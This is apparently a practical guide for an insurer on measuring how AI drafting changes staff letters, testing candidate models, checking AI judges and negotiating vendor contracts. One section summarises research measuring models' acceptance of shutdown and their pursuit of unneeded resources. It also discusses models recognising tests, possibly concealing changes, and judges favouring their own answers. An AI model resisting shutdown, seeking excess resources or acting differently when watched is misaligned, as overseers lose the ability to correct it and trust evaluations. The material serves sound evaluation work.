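| Shared phrases | Four-word phrases also found in another text ÷ all four-word phrases in the text | 7 ÷ 8 = 0.88 | 0 ÷ 8 = 0 |

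As with tone, the insurer should record the spread of lengths as well as the average.

*Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) points out that text length skews the type-token ratio, because the longer a text gets, the less likely the next word is to be new. Shorter letters will therefore look more varied even if the writing is just as repetitive. A moving-average version reduces the problem by calculating the ratio in overlapping windows of equal size, such as 50 words.

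The compression ratio picks up repetition of any length. Programs such as gzip shrink a file by storing repeated strings only once, so a file of similar letters shrinks more:

compression ratio = original size ÷ compressed size

If 1,000 old letters take up 2 megabytes and compress to 0.8, the compression ratio is 2.5. If the same volume of new letters compresses to 0.5 megabytes, the ratio is 4, which means much more repetition. Real differences can be far smaller. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports a ratio of 2.90 for stories people wrote alone and 3.06 for stories they wrote with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The paper comes with free software for these measures. Those stories were about equally long, and according to the paper, scores are not meaningfully comparable when lengths differ. One remedy is to cut all texts to the same length, but in a refusal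 letter this could remove the paragraph on how to appeal.

A template can also be a sentence structure repeated with different words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for repeated sequences of parts of speech, such as adjective, noun, "and", adjective, noun. Their template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one common sequence. For summaries of film reviews, the rate was 95% for models and 38% for human texts. For medical evidence reviews, a formulaic genre, the rates were closer, at 88% for models and 83% for people. Per word, the human reviews contained more templates than those of seven of the nine models. Refusal letters are probably formulaic too, so the insurer should compare new letters with its own old ones rather than with a general standard for human writing.

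### Average similarity of embeddings

Two letters can say the same thing without sharing a phrase. Researchers use embeddings to detect this. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that an encoder model computes from a text, ideally so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two texts, a program treats each list as a vector, scales it to length 1, multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The sum is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

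Suppose three letters have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The similarities of the three pairs are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.96, and their average is 0.79. For thousands of letters, a shortcut avoids comparing every pair. With n letters, add up all the embeddings to get a single list s, then calculate:

average similarity = (s · s − n) ÷ (n × (n − 1))

Here s is (2.4, 1.4), so s · s, the sum of the squares of its numbers, is 7.72. The result is (7.72 − 3) ÷ 6 = 0.79, as before.

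This measure can be badly wrong when letters change length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) reexamined Liu's earlier finding that comments by conservatives on a Reddit forum began to grow more alike after late 2022, while comments by liberals on another forum changed far less. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any real change in what people were saying. The replacements still reproduced 81% of the difference between the groups. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference disappeared.

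The insurer can run the same test on its letters, but it should use an encoder trained to compare sentences, which the original study's encoder was not, and compare letters only with others of similar length. In the Reddit data, major political events made comments more alike for several weeks because everyone was discussing the same news. A big storm could do the same to the insurer's letters, so it should compare water damage refusals with other water damage refusals.

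### How much to record, and from how far back

The insurer should keep every letter it lawfully can and have people read a sample. If the readers take one random letter from each of the 480 handlers, an indicator near 50% will have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 480)). At five minutes a letter, each reader will need 40 hours. Comparing teams requires a larger sample.

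The letters should cover at least a full year, because burst pipes and storms are seasonal. Two years are better, since they can show whether letters were already changing. But a longer baseline can mislead. In the Reddit study, conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then leveled off. The original analysis used a baseline starting in 2019 and found a clear break after 2022. When the baseline started in 2021 instead, the break was a third of the size and could have been due to chance. The insurer should therefore plot its indicators month by month, and later report any change against baselines with two starting dates.

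Many organizations will find that staff already use AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the last letters that are almost certainly free of it are now four years old, and policies and regulations may have changed since. The insurer can use both these old letters and letters from the months just before the new model arrives as baselines. It can also estimate how many handlers already use AI through an anonymous survey, and collect unaided writing samples to see how they write without it today. If handlers' habits have already moved in the model's direction, a recent baseline alone will understate the total change.

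### Why the archive should be frozen

Letters written before the insurer adopted the model can't be replaced, so it should make a read-only copy before routine deletion removes them. It should keep the full text as well as any counts, because in two years someone may want to measure a feature that nobody thought of at the start, such as how often letters admit a mistake.

The copy should include each letter's date, type of claim and outcome, and the house templates and style guide in force at the time. Letters that team leaders sent back, with their comments, are especially valuable because they record what readers expected, which a finished letter shows only indirectly. The insurer should also save the readers' original scores. If the same people score the same letters again in two years and are noticeably more lenient, their standards may have changed. The insurer should keep some of the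 archive out of prompts and fine-tuning so that it can later test the model on unseen letters.

### Privacy and consultation

The archive holds personal data about customers, such as any illness or debt mentioned in the letters, and about the staff who wrote them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to collect personal data for a stated purpose, keep only what that purpose needs, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Permission to store a letter for handling a claim doesn't automatically cover studying how staff write. If the insurer has to delete the letters, it can keep anonymous counts, but it won't be able to apply new indicators to the deleted letters.

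Staff have reason to worry that a study of drift will be used to rank them. The insurer can replace names with codes, give the key to someone outside the staff's line of management, and report results only for groups. Codes don't make the letters anonymous, since colleagues may recognize a handler's style. Running the encoder on the insurer's own computers avoids sending the letters to another company.

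The insurer should consult staff before it starts measuring. In Germany, for example, works councils have a legal say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. Even where the law doesn't require consultation, measuring in secret could spoil the data, because handlers who discover that someone is scoring their letters may start writing to raise the score. The insurer should tell them what it will measure and commit in writing not to use the results to appraise anyone. It can keep the exact formula of a held-back indicator confidential, as long as staff representatives know it.

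## Testing a model's defaults on the organization's own tasks

The baseline records how the insurer's staff write. A test battery, a fixed set of tasks given to each candidate model, shows how each model writes without instructions on how to write. Staff tend to keep most of a draft's wording, so the difference between their writing and a model's is probably the insurer's best forecast of how its letters will change. Vendors' benchmark scores help little, because they mostly measure whether a model can do a task, and any leading model can write a refusal letter.

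### Building the battery

The tasks should come from real work. The insurer could draw 40 refused claims at random from its archive and give each model what the handler had, such as the policy, the customer's account and the plumber's report. If someone on the project picks the claims instead, they will probably choose interesting ones, which are not typical. The insurer should replace customers' names and addresses with invented ones before sending anything to a vendor.

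Each file comes with the letter a handler sent, as the human baseline. One letter per file doesn't show how much good handlers differ, so for perhaps ten of the files, two or three more handlers should write the letter without AI. If experienced handlers disagree about whether to mention a second plumber's report, a model that leaves it out hasn't departed from the house style.

Staff will ask for the same letter in different words. One handler types "refuse kitchen, slow leak, see report", while another writes a full paragraph. Each task therefore needs several paraphrases, preferably ones handlers wrote themselves, with typos left in.

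The insurer should add a second set of tasks in which two values conflict, because a model with unlimited room to answer can satisfy both. Suppose a customer has been on hold for twenty minutes, the refusal takes three sentences to explain, and the handler asks for "something I can send right now". One model may cut the explanation, another may cut the sympathy, and a third may ignore the hurry. None of these is simply wrong, so the score records which value the model sacrificed. These tasks work best in pairs that differ only in urgency, with handlers answering both versions too. Other pairs could set candor against kindness, for example by having the model respond to a hopeless claim from someone recently bereaved.

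If every model does the same thing on a conflict task, the insurer can rewrite the task, since it doesn't help tell the candidates apart. The insurer should leave the randomly drawn tasks unchanged so that they still represent its work, and it should report results for the two sets separately.

### Running the candidates

The models should get only the task, because a style guide, sample letter or system prompt would hide the default that the insurer wants to see. The insurer can later rerun the same requests with a system prompt to see what it changes. Each request should start a fresh conversation, and each model should answer every request twice. With 40 tasks, four paraphrases of each, two answers per paraphrase and three candidate models, the test produces 960 replies. The insurer should run all the candidates over the same few days and keep every reply, along with the exact model name,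 date and settings.

Developers usually test through the API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model, because a script can send 960 requests overnight. But staff may work in a chat product such as ChatGPT. Chat products typically add the vendor's own instructions to every conversation, and may also search the web, remember earlier conversations or send easy requests to a smaller model. An API test leaves all of this out. A deployer testing only through the API could have missed OpenAI's January 2026 cut to thinking time in ChatGPT.

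The insurer should therefore test through whichever route its staff will use. If that is a chat product that doesn't allow automated testing, someone can paste in one paraphrase of each task, with memory switched off. For 40 tasks and three products, this is about a day's work. The insurer can then send the same requests through the API and compare the answers to see whether the larger automated test is a fair substitute.

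### Telling a difference from noise

Suppose model A explains how the policy clause applies in 62% of its replies, and model B does so in 55%. Models answer differently each time, so two runs of the same model would also give different percentages. The insurer needs to know how large a gap could arise by chance.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a method for detecting changes in a model's safety-related behavior, such as whether it accepts being shut down and whether it turns down money, access or influence that its task doesn't require. For each of these two topics, Kaplan wrote 30 questions and had another model write six paraphrases of each. A third test used 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Kaplan adapted the method from *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*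 (Kaplan, 2026), which measured whether cheaper ways of running a model make its output worse.

The first step is a null test, in which each model answers every question twice and the tester compares the two sets of answers. Both sets come from the same model, so the true difference is zero and any measured difference is noise. Kaplan did this for 40 versions of the models. On the self-interest questions, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. If the insurer finds a "significant" difference between a model and itself much more often than one time in twenty, something is wrong with the setup or the calculation.

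Next, the tester compares models A and B task by task. Some claims need more explanation than others, whichever model writes the letter. Subtracting B's score from A's on the same claim keeps that variation from adding noise to the comparison.

The unit of statistical analysis is the task rather than the paraphrase. A model that skips the explanation for one wording of a claim will probably skip it for the other three, so four paraphrases aren't four independent pieces of evidence. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between paraphrases increased the variance of some comparisons up to threefold. Counting four paraphrases of each of 40 tasks as 160 separate tasks could make a test look up to twice as precise as it is.

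Kaplan also measured where the noise came from. Scoring the same replies a second time gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and the scoring model accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability. Most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models. Adding tasks will therefore usually improve precision more than using a better scorer, but it won't correct a scorer that is consistently wrong in one direction.

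### A worked example

For each task, the insurer calculates the share of model A's eight replies that explain the clause, does the same for model B, and subtracts. This gives 40 paired differences. Two formulas then show how precise the comparison is:

standard error = standard deviation of the paired differences ÷ √(number of tasks)

minimum detectable change = 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A measured difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all tests would miss it by chance. If it were 0.84 standard errors larger, the chance of detecting it would rise to 80%. For a 90% chance, the insurer would multiply the result by 1.16.

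Suppose the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.20.

| Tasks | Standard error | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.20 ÷ √40 = 0.032 | 8.9 percentage points |
| 160 | 0.20 ÷ √160 = 0.016 | 4.4 percentage points |

Halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many tasks. Whether the extra testing is worthwhile depends on what the insurer would do with the result. If the insurer would choose the cheaper model unless the other were at least 10 points better, 40 tasks are enough.

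The measured gap between A and B is 7 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 13. The gap is statistically significant even though it is below the minimum detectable change, which is the smallest true difference the test is likely to detect. With 40 tasks, a true difference of 7 points would produce a significant result only about 60% of the time, so the insurer was somewhat lucky to detect the gap and should be cautious about its size.

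When a test detects no difference, the insurer should report how large a difference it could have missed. Kaplan does this with an equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. If A and B had differed by only 1 point over 40 tasks, the interval would run from −4.2 to +6.2, so the bound would be 6.2 points. The insurer could then report "no difference larger than about 6 points", which is more useful than "no difference".

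The comparison with staff matters more than the one between models. Here are some invented results for the whole battery:

| Share of letters that explain the clause | Handlers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly drawn claims | 88% | 62% | 55% |
| Conflict tasks, no hurry | 90% | 70% | 58% |
| Conflict tasks, customer waiting | 82% | 31% | 52% |

On ordinary claims, both models are much further from the handlers than from each other. The comparison with the handlers is rougher because each file has only one handler's letter. With a standard deviation of 0.40, the 95% interval for the 26-point gap between handlers and model A runs from about 14 to 38 points, so the direction is clear. On the conflict tasks, when a customer is waiting, A drops the explanation in more than half of the letters that would otherwise have had it, while B hardly changes. If the department is usually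 in a hurry, B may be the better choice.

The insurer should decide in advance which comparison matters most. Comparing three pairs of models on each of the four letter indicators makes 12 comparisons. If these were independent and all the models were identical, testing each at the 5% level would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Checking the test with a known change

A test may show no difference because it is too insensitive to detect one. To check for this, Kaplan created changes of known strength by fine-tuning models on answers to 6,000 medical questions. For some models all the answers were correct, and for others between 1% and 100% were subtly harmful.

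The insurer can do something similar without training a model. It takes a copy of model A's replies, deletes the explanation of the clause from a random fifth of them, and scores the whole set again. The share with an explanation should fall by a fifth, from 62% to about 50%. If the measured share barely changes, the scorer is probably counting something else as an explanation, such as the mention of a clause number.

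The study's main result came from Kaplan's doses. Kaplan tested one of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, both with and without step-by-step reasoning before its answers. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of answers that turned down unneeded resources, compared with the version Kaplan trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
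|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, the model looked unchanged with reasoning on, in a test precise enough to rule out a shift of more than about 3 points. With reasoning off, it shifted by 30 points. Measurements of its internal activity also showed that the training had changed it. In a follow-up, 256 tokens of reasoning, roughly a long paragraph, were enough to reduce a 21-point shift to 5 points. Kaplan suggests that the training affected direct answers most because its examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning lets the model's original safety training override the new training.

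A deployer can rely on test results only for the reasoning setting it tested. A company may reduce reasoning to save time and money, and a vendor may shorten it for all customers. The insurer should run its tests at the setting its staff will use and again at the lowest reasoning setting.

An overall score can also hide a large change in one trait. In the study's preliminary run across seven traits, the model trained on harmful advice scored only 2.6 points lower on average, which was within the noise, but its score for self-interest fell by about 18 points. An insurer that combined its indicators into a single "quality" score could similarly miss a large loss of candor.

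Kaplan deliberately changed two small models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and measured their safety traits. Nobody has shown that reasoning hides a model's habits of length, warmth or structure in the same way. The precision may not carry over to the insurer's letters either. With 30 questions, the smallest detectable change in self-interest was about 3 points when nearly every answer was good, and between 6.5 and 11 points when answers varied more. For the 35 harmful requests, which had no paraphrases, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points. Letters are probably closer to the noisier cases, so the insurer should calculate its own figures.

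### When a model does the scoring

One person would need 80 hours to read 960 replies at five minutes each, so the insurer will probably want a model to score most of them. AI judges are cheap and consistent, but *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a consistent judge may not agree with people. It cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings.

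The best-known problem with AI judges is a preference for longer answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarized 200 science articles and four judges chose between the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. When the researchers held all summaries to 10% of the article's length, the slightly longer one won only 57%. No people rated these summaries, so some of the longer ones may have been better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, offers stronger evidence of a bias. When human annotators called two answers a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time.

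Newer judges may have the opposite problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five current models on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The median judge chose correctly 97% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 85% when the researchers padded the better answer with unnecessary words, and to 30% when they instead rewrote it in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, and the questions came from mathematics and science, where emotion is out of place. Even so, an insurer that wants to measure care should be wary of a judge that may mark letters down for sounding warm.

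A preference for AI-like writing would be worse, because it would distort the comparison between models and staff. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares how people and an AI judge rated 100 short stories by people and 100 by AI on 11 qualities. The raters weren't told who had written the stories. Human raters saw a significant difference on only two qualities, both in favor of the AI stories. The AI judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11, and it gave every AI story a perfect score on six of them, so it couldn't have helped anyone choose between models on those six either.

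People sometimes prefer AI text too. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters tended to find scientific texts clearer and more exciting after a model had revised them. So a judge that prefers the model's letters may be right, and the insurer can find out only by asking its own staff.

Judge models also favor their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank the eight anonymized answers to each question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The insurer should therefore not use a candidate model as the judge, and should preferably avoid other models from the same vendor too.

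Formatting also affects which answers model judges prefer. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings and bullet points. Four of five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. The judges were older models, but removing formatting before scoring takes so little effort that it is still worth doing.

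If the judge compares two letters side by side, it should see them in both orders, because some judges favor one position. Lukassen and colleagues found that this bias has almost disappeared from current general-purpose models, but not from a new kind of model that returns only a probability for each verdict. These models cost about a 37th as much, which makes them attractive for a large test. The judge should also be allowed to call a tie. Zarei and colleagues found that allowing ties and comparing criterion by criterion together cut disagreements between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

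### Checking the judge against staff

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases matter little when it rates the same model before and after a change, because they cancel out. They may not cancel if the change affects something the judge is biased about, such as length. The insurer also has no reason to expect them to cancel when it compares a model's writing with its staff's, since the judge may treat the two differently.

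To check, the insurer could have team leaders score 100 letters written by handlers and 100 written by a model, shuffled together and without names, on a question such as whether the letter explains how the clause applies. The judge would then score the same letters on the same question.

| | Handlers' letters | Model's letters |
|---|---|---|
| Team leaders say yes | 70% | 60% |
| Judge says yes | 62% | 74% |

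The team leaders put the handlers ahead by 10 points, while the judge puts the model ahead by 12. Yet the judge and the team leaders could agree on as many as 89% of the letters, with a kappa of 0.75, which many researchers would accept. The insurer should therefore calculate the judge's average error separately for each source of letters and compare the results. A high correlation isn't enough either. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on executive decisions, an AI judge's scores correlated strongly with people's, but the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst, which would make the gaps between candidates look larger than they are.

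If the judge fails, the insurer can make the question more specific, show the judge examples that team leaders have scored, or have people score that indicator. Examples can help a lot. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3,000 expert judgments comparing literature reviews written by people and by AI systems. Standard AI judges' rankings of the systems had a correlation of only 0.47 with the experts' rankings. After the researchers calibrated a judge with the experts' votes, the correlation rose to about 0.78. The insurer should test any improved judge on letters that it didn't use as examples.

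### Why planted errors are too easy

Planting errors in good letters and counting how many a judge catches may make the judge look better than it is. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) shows why, using a private collection of documents that AI coding agents edited every day, including the rules the agents had to follow. Once a month, an AI audit searched the collection for outdated statements. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested this audit on a copy that contained 47 real outdated statements and 20 planted errors.

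| Model that ran the audit | Real errors found | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |

The true gap may be wider, because an earlier AI audit had found 22 of the 47 real errors, which biased the list toward errors such an audit can detect. All nine runs missed 12 of the real errors. The test used one person's collection and three runs per model, so the exact percentages mean little elsewhere.

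The kind of error seems to explain much of the difference. Most of the planted errors, such as wrong schedules, openly contradicted another file. The audits found every wrong schedule but only a third of the planted errors that misdescribed what a program did. In a refusal letter, a missing explanation is similarly easy to notice, but a plausible one that misreads the policy is not. Deleting explanations is still a useful check that the scoring responds at all, but the insurer should also use the letters that team leaders sent back before the rollout, because those contain the mistakes people really make.

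### Whether the model recognizes the test

Models can often detect when they are being tested, and a model that behaves differently in tests can hide a change from any set of test questions. Two AI judges gave Kaplan's questions an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. But the questions that looked most like a test showed at least as much change as the others. In one experiment, the model mentioned being tested in its reasoning on 75% of the questions, and its answers didn't shift at all. Kaplan concludes that recognizing the test probably didn't affect these results, but didn't study a model that hides a change on purpose.

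The insurer's test requests may differ from real ones in ordinary ways. They may be tidier, contain all the facts and arrive one at a time, whereas a handler may paste in half a file and then ask for three revisions. This problem is more likely than concealment by the model, since there is little obvious reason to conceal something like the length of its letters. Using real requests from staff reduces the problem and makes the test harder to recognize.

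The best check is a small pilot in which some claims handlers use the model for a few weeks and the insurer keeps its first drafts. If 62% of the letters from the test battery explain the clause but only 45% of the pilot drafts for similar claims do, the insurer should rely on the pilot figure and look for what the battery left out.

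## What to ask of a vendor before and during the contract

The test battery shows only how a model writes on the day of the test. The product the insurer buys and the terms it agrees with the vendor determine whether it can keep that model, hear about changes to it and test its replacement. The right terms give the insurer the time and records it needs to tell a change in the model from a change in its own staff's standards.

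### Questions for the tender

The insurer has the most leverage while vendors are still competing for its business. US federal agencies already work from a standard list of things to request at this stage. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office known as M-26-04, requires agencies to ask every vendor of a language model for at least four things:

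- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes training, known risks and test results
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the memo's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

A private buyer can often find the first three on the vendor's website, but they may say little about how the model writes a letter. The memo's optional list is more useful. Agencies that need more assurance can ask about the vendor's system prompts, its content filters, and tools for comparing the outputs of different models. They can also ask what a reseller has changed, for example by adding its own system prompt or fine-tuning the model. OMB tells agencies to limit these requests to matters that bear on truth and neutrality. The insurer can ask the same questions about style:

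- Which exact model version will answer our staff?
- What standing instructions does the product add to each request, and do any of them concern length, tone, formatting or disclaimers?
- What can you change without changing the version name?
- Do you ever shorten the model's thinking time or send some requests to a smaller model?
- Where do you announce changes in how an existing version behaves?
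- May we test the product automatically and compare it with competitors' products?

A vendor that refuses to show its instructions might still say whether they mention length or tone, which is most of what the insurer needs to know. OMB also warns that a reseller may have less information than the developer, so the insurer should ask who runs the model.

### What nine providers disclose

Public documents already answer some of these questions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on 29 questions about versions, changes and safety tests. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. The average score was 44% of the maximum.

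| What the provider offers or publishes | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one exact version | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Notes on behavior changes in existing models | 3 or 4 |
| Notes on changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| A way to match the model in use to a published safety test | 0 |

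The paper gives both three and four as the number of providers that document behavior changes. Either way, most providers announce new models and prices more reliably than changes in how existing models behave, so the insurer can't treat the lack of a changelog entry as evidence that nothing has changed.

One person assigned the scores, and a co-author then checked the evidence for each. A zero means the researchers found nothing public, so a vendor might still offer more in a private contract.

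A buyer can learn little from a version name alone. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. Even specialists can misread names. Abraham and Bucknall give "claude-sonnet-4-6" as an example of an alias, but it is a snapshot. The insurer should therefore ask the vendor to confirm in writing that the name in the contract will always refer to the same version.

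Seven of the nine providers offer both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven discloses which model snapshot the chatbot uses. If the insurer wants a fixed version, it will probably have to buy API access or a drafting tool built on the API.

The researchers also scored seven hosts, companies such as Amazon and Together AI that run models from several developers. The choice of host can affect how a model behaves. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Hosts may also run a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save money, which can change its answers. Only Together AI discloses the precision for each model. But a host may keep an old model available longer than its developer does. Amazon listed Claude 3 Haiku until September 2026, 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API.

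Replicate offers the strongest form of fixed version in the sample. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the deployment itself. A buyer who records the hash during a trial can later check that it is still using the same version.

### Why nobody can tie a safety test to the model in use

To rely on a published test, a buyer needs to know which version the vendor tested and whether the same version is answering the buyer's requests. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers use snapshots with names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results.

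Anthropic was the only provider that named a snapshot it had tested. But some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. The version name returned with each API reply is also only the vendor's claim. Abraham and Bucknall found no way for an outsider to check that the weights, system prompt and filters are the ones the vendor tested.

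This isn't evidence that vendors secretly swap models. Most of these results concern matters such as refusing harmful requests and are of little use to the insurer, but the same problem affects its own trial. Even if 62% of a model's letters explain the policy clause in March, the insurer can't be sure that the same system is writing its letters in June. A snapshot makes it more likely that the system is the same, but only another test can confirm that the letters haven't changed.

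### Permission to run the trial

Before the trial, the insurer should check that the vendor's terms allow it. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine providers restrict or might restrict benchmarking. Cohere's explicitly prohibit using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader restrictions on competing products, which the researchers think could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

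An insurer that compares refusal letters isn't building a rival model, so the broader restrictions are unlikely to be a problem. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, reportedly in part because of benchmarking, but OpenAI is a direct competitor. Explicit bans on benchmarking, such as the one in Together AI's terms, are a greater concern. If a candidate's terms contain one, the insurer should get written permission before testing.

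The scorecard question also covers publishing the results. The insurer can ask for less, since it only needs to share the results with its own staff, auditors and regulators. A vendor worried about unflattering public comparisons may find this easier to accept.

### What public buyers get in their contracts

Governments have far more bargaining power than a mid-sized insurer, so the terms in their contracts are roughly the most a private buyer can expect from a large vendor. The contracts also show what governments have overlooked.

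The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, turns OMB's memo into a contract clause. The vendor must give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation if they are likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety. It must also check every year that the system still complies. If the vendor doesn't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment or stop using parts of the system. The clause doesn't say how many days' notice the vendor must give. It would also let a vendor change the model to write letters half as long without telling the department, as long as the shorter letters were accurate, neutral and safe.

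The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US agencies, has a more detailed clause. It took effect on October 19, 2026. As Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains, it is a departure from GSA's regulations that remains policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Several of its terms would help a buyer who is worried about drift:

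- **Overlap.** Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the successor alongside it, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- **Notice.** The contractor has seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or behavioral constraints, or makes outputs less truthful or the system perform worse.
- **Testing.** The agency can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government".

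Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access, and that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may learn of it only after it happens. When another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and try to arrange access to the successor model. A private buyer that uses a reseller will face the same problem.

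Of the three rights, only the testing right clearly covers style, because an agency could choose length or templating as one of its "other factors". It also covers the system as the agency has configured it, which is closer to what staff use than a vendor's demonstration. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, so it should also override bans on benchmarking.

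European and international guidance covers similar topics. The EU's voluntary model clauses for buying AI, which public buyers updated in 2025, cover areas including data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. One version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version is for others. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the act. It covers documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety and security. Developers that sign it agree to give information to companies that build AI systems on their models, which may not include companies whose staff only use a chatbot. IEEE 3119, a 2025 standard from the engineering association IEEE, describes how public bodies should buy AI, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract.

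None of these three covers a model's style or whether staff's standards are changing, though the clauses and the standard allow a buyer to add its own requirements. The insurer can use them as a checklist for safety, bias and accuracy, but has to write the terms about letters itself.

### Which changes the vendor should report

Many of these rules depend on the word "material", and Abraham and Bucknall criticize regulators for rarely defining it. They propose three triggers, each of which would create a different duty for the provider.

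| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model's benchmark scores or refusals change a lot, or it gains a dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Replies to a large fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider edits something around the model, such as its system prompt, filters, routing or computing budget | Log and disclose the edit within a fixed period |

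These triggers are meant for regulators, but a private contract could use them too. The component trigger is the simplest, because the vendor knows when it has edited a system prompt and nobody has to measure anything. But it could also produce many notices about trivial edits. The insurer can limit it to edits that could affect the length, tone, structure or content of replies, though the vendor then decides which edits qualify.

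The drift trigger doesn't depend on the vendor's judgment. For example, the insurer and vendor could agree that a change of 10 percentage points in the share of letters explaining the clause counts as material. With 40 tasks and a standard error of 3.2 points, as in the earlier comparison of two models, chance alone would set this off about once in 600 tests. But a true change of exactly 10 points would set it off only half the time. To catch changes of that size reliably, the insurer needs a lower threshold or more tasks.

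Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative. They also warn that providers may tune their models to the test prompts while behavior changes elsewhere. The insurer can reduce this risk by sharing a few sample tasks with the vendor and keeping the rest private.

### Terms to put in the contract

The insurer could start from the wording below and have a lawyer adapt it. The periods are examples.

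| Term | Plain wording |
|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot | The vendor will answer our requests with the version named in this contract and will not point that name at another version. |
| Notice | The vendor will tell us 60 days before it retires this version. It will tell us 10 working days before it changes instructions, filters, routing or thinking time in a way that could affect the length, tone, structure or content of replies. It can make urgent security changes immediately and tell us within seven days. |
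| Overlap | We can use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days. This period starts when the new version is available through the route our staff use. |
| Version record | Every reply will come with the exact version name and a code that changes whenever the vendor changes the settings around the model. |
| Testing | We and our contractors may run automated tests, compare the service with other products, and share the results with our staff, auditors and regulators. This term overrides any other. |
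| Exit | If a new version fails the agreed test and the vendor does not fix it within 30 days, we can leave without penalty and recover prepaid fees. The vendor will let us export our data, then delete it along with any model fine-tuned on it, and confirm the deletion in writing. |

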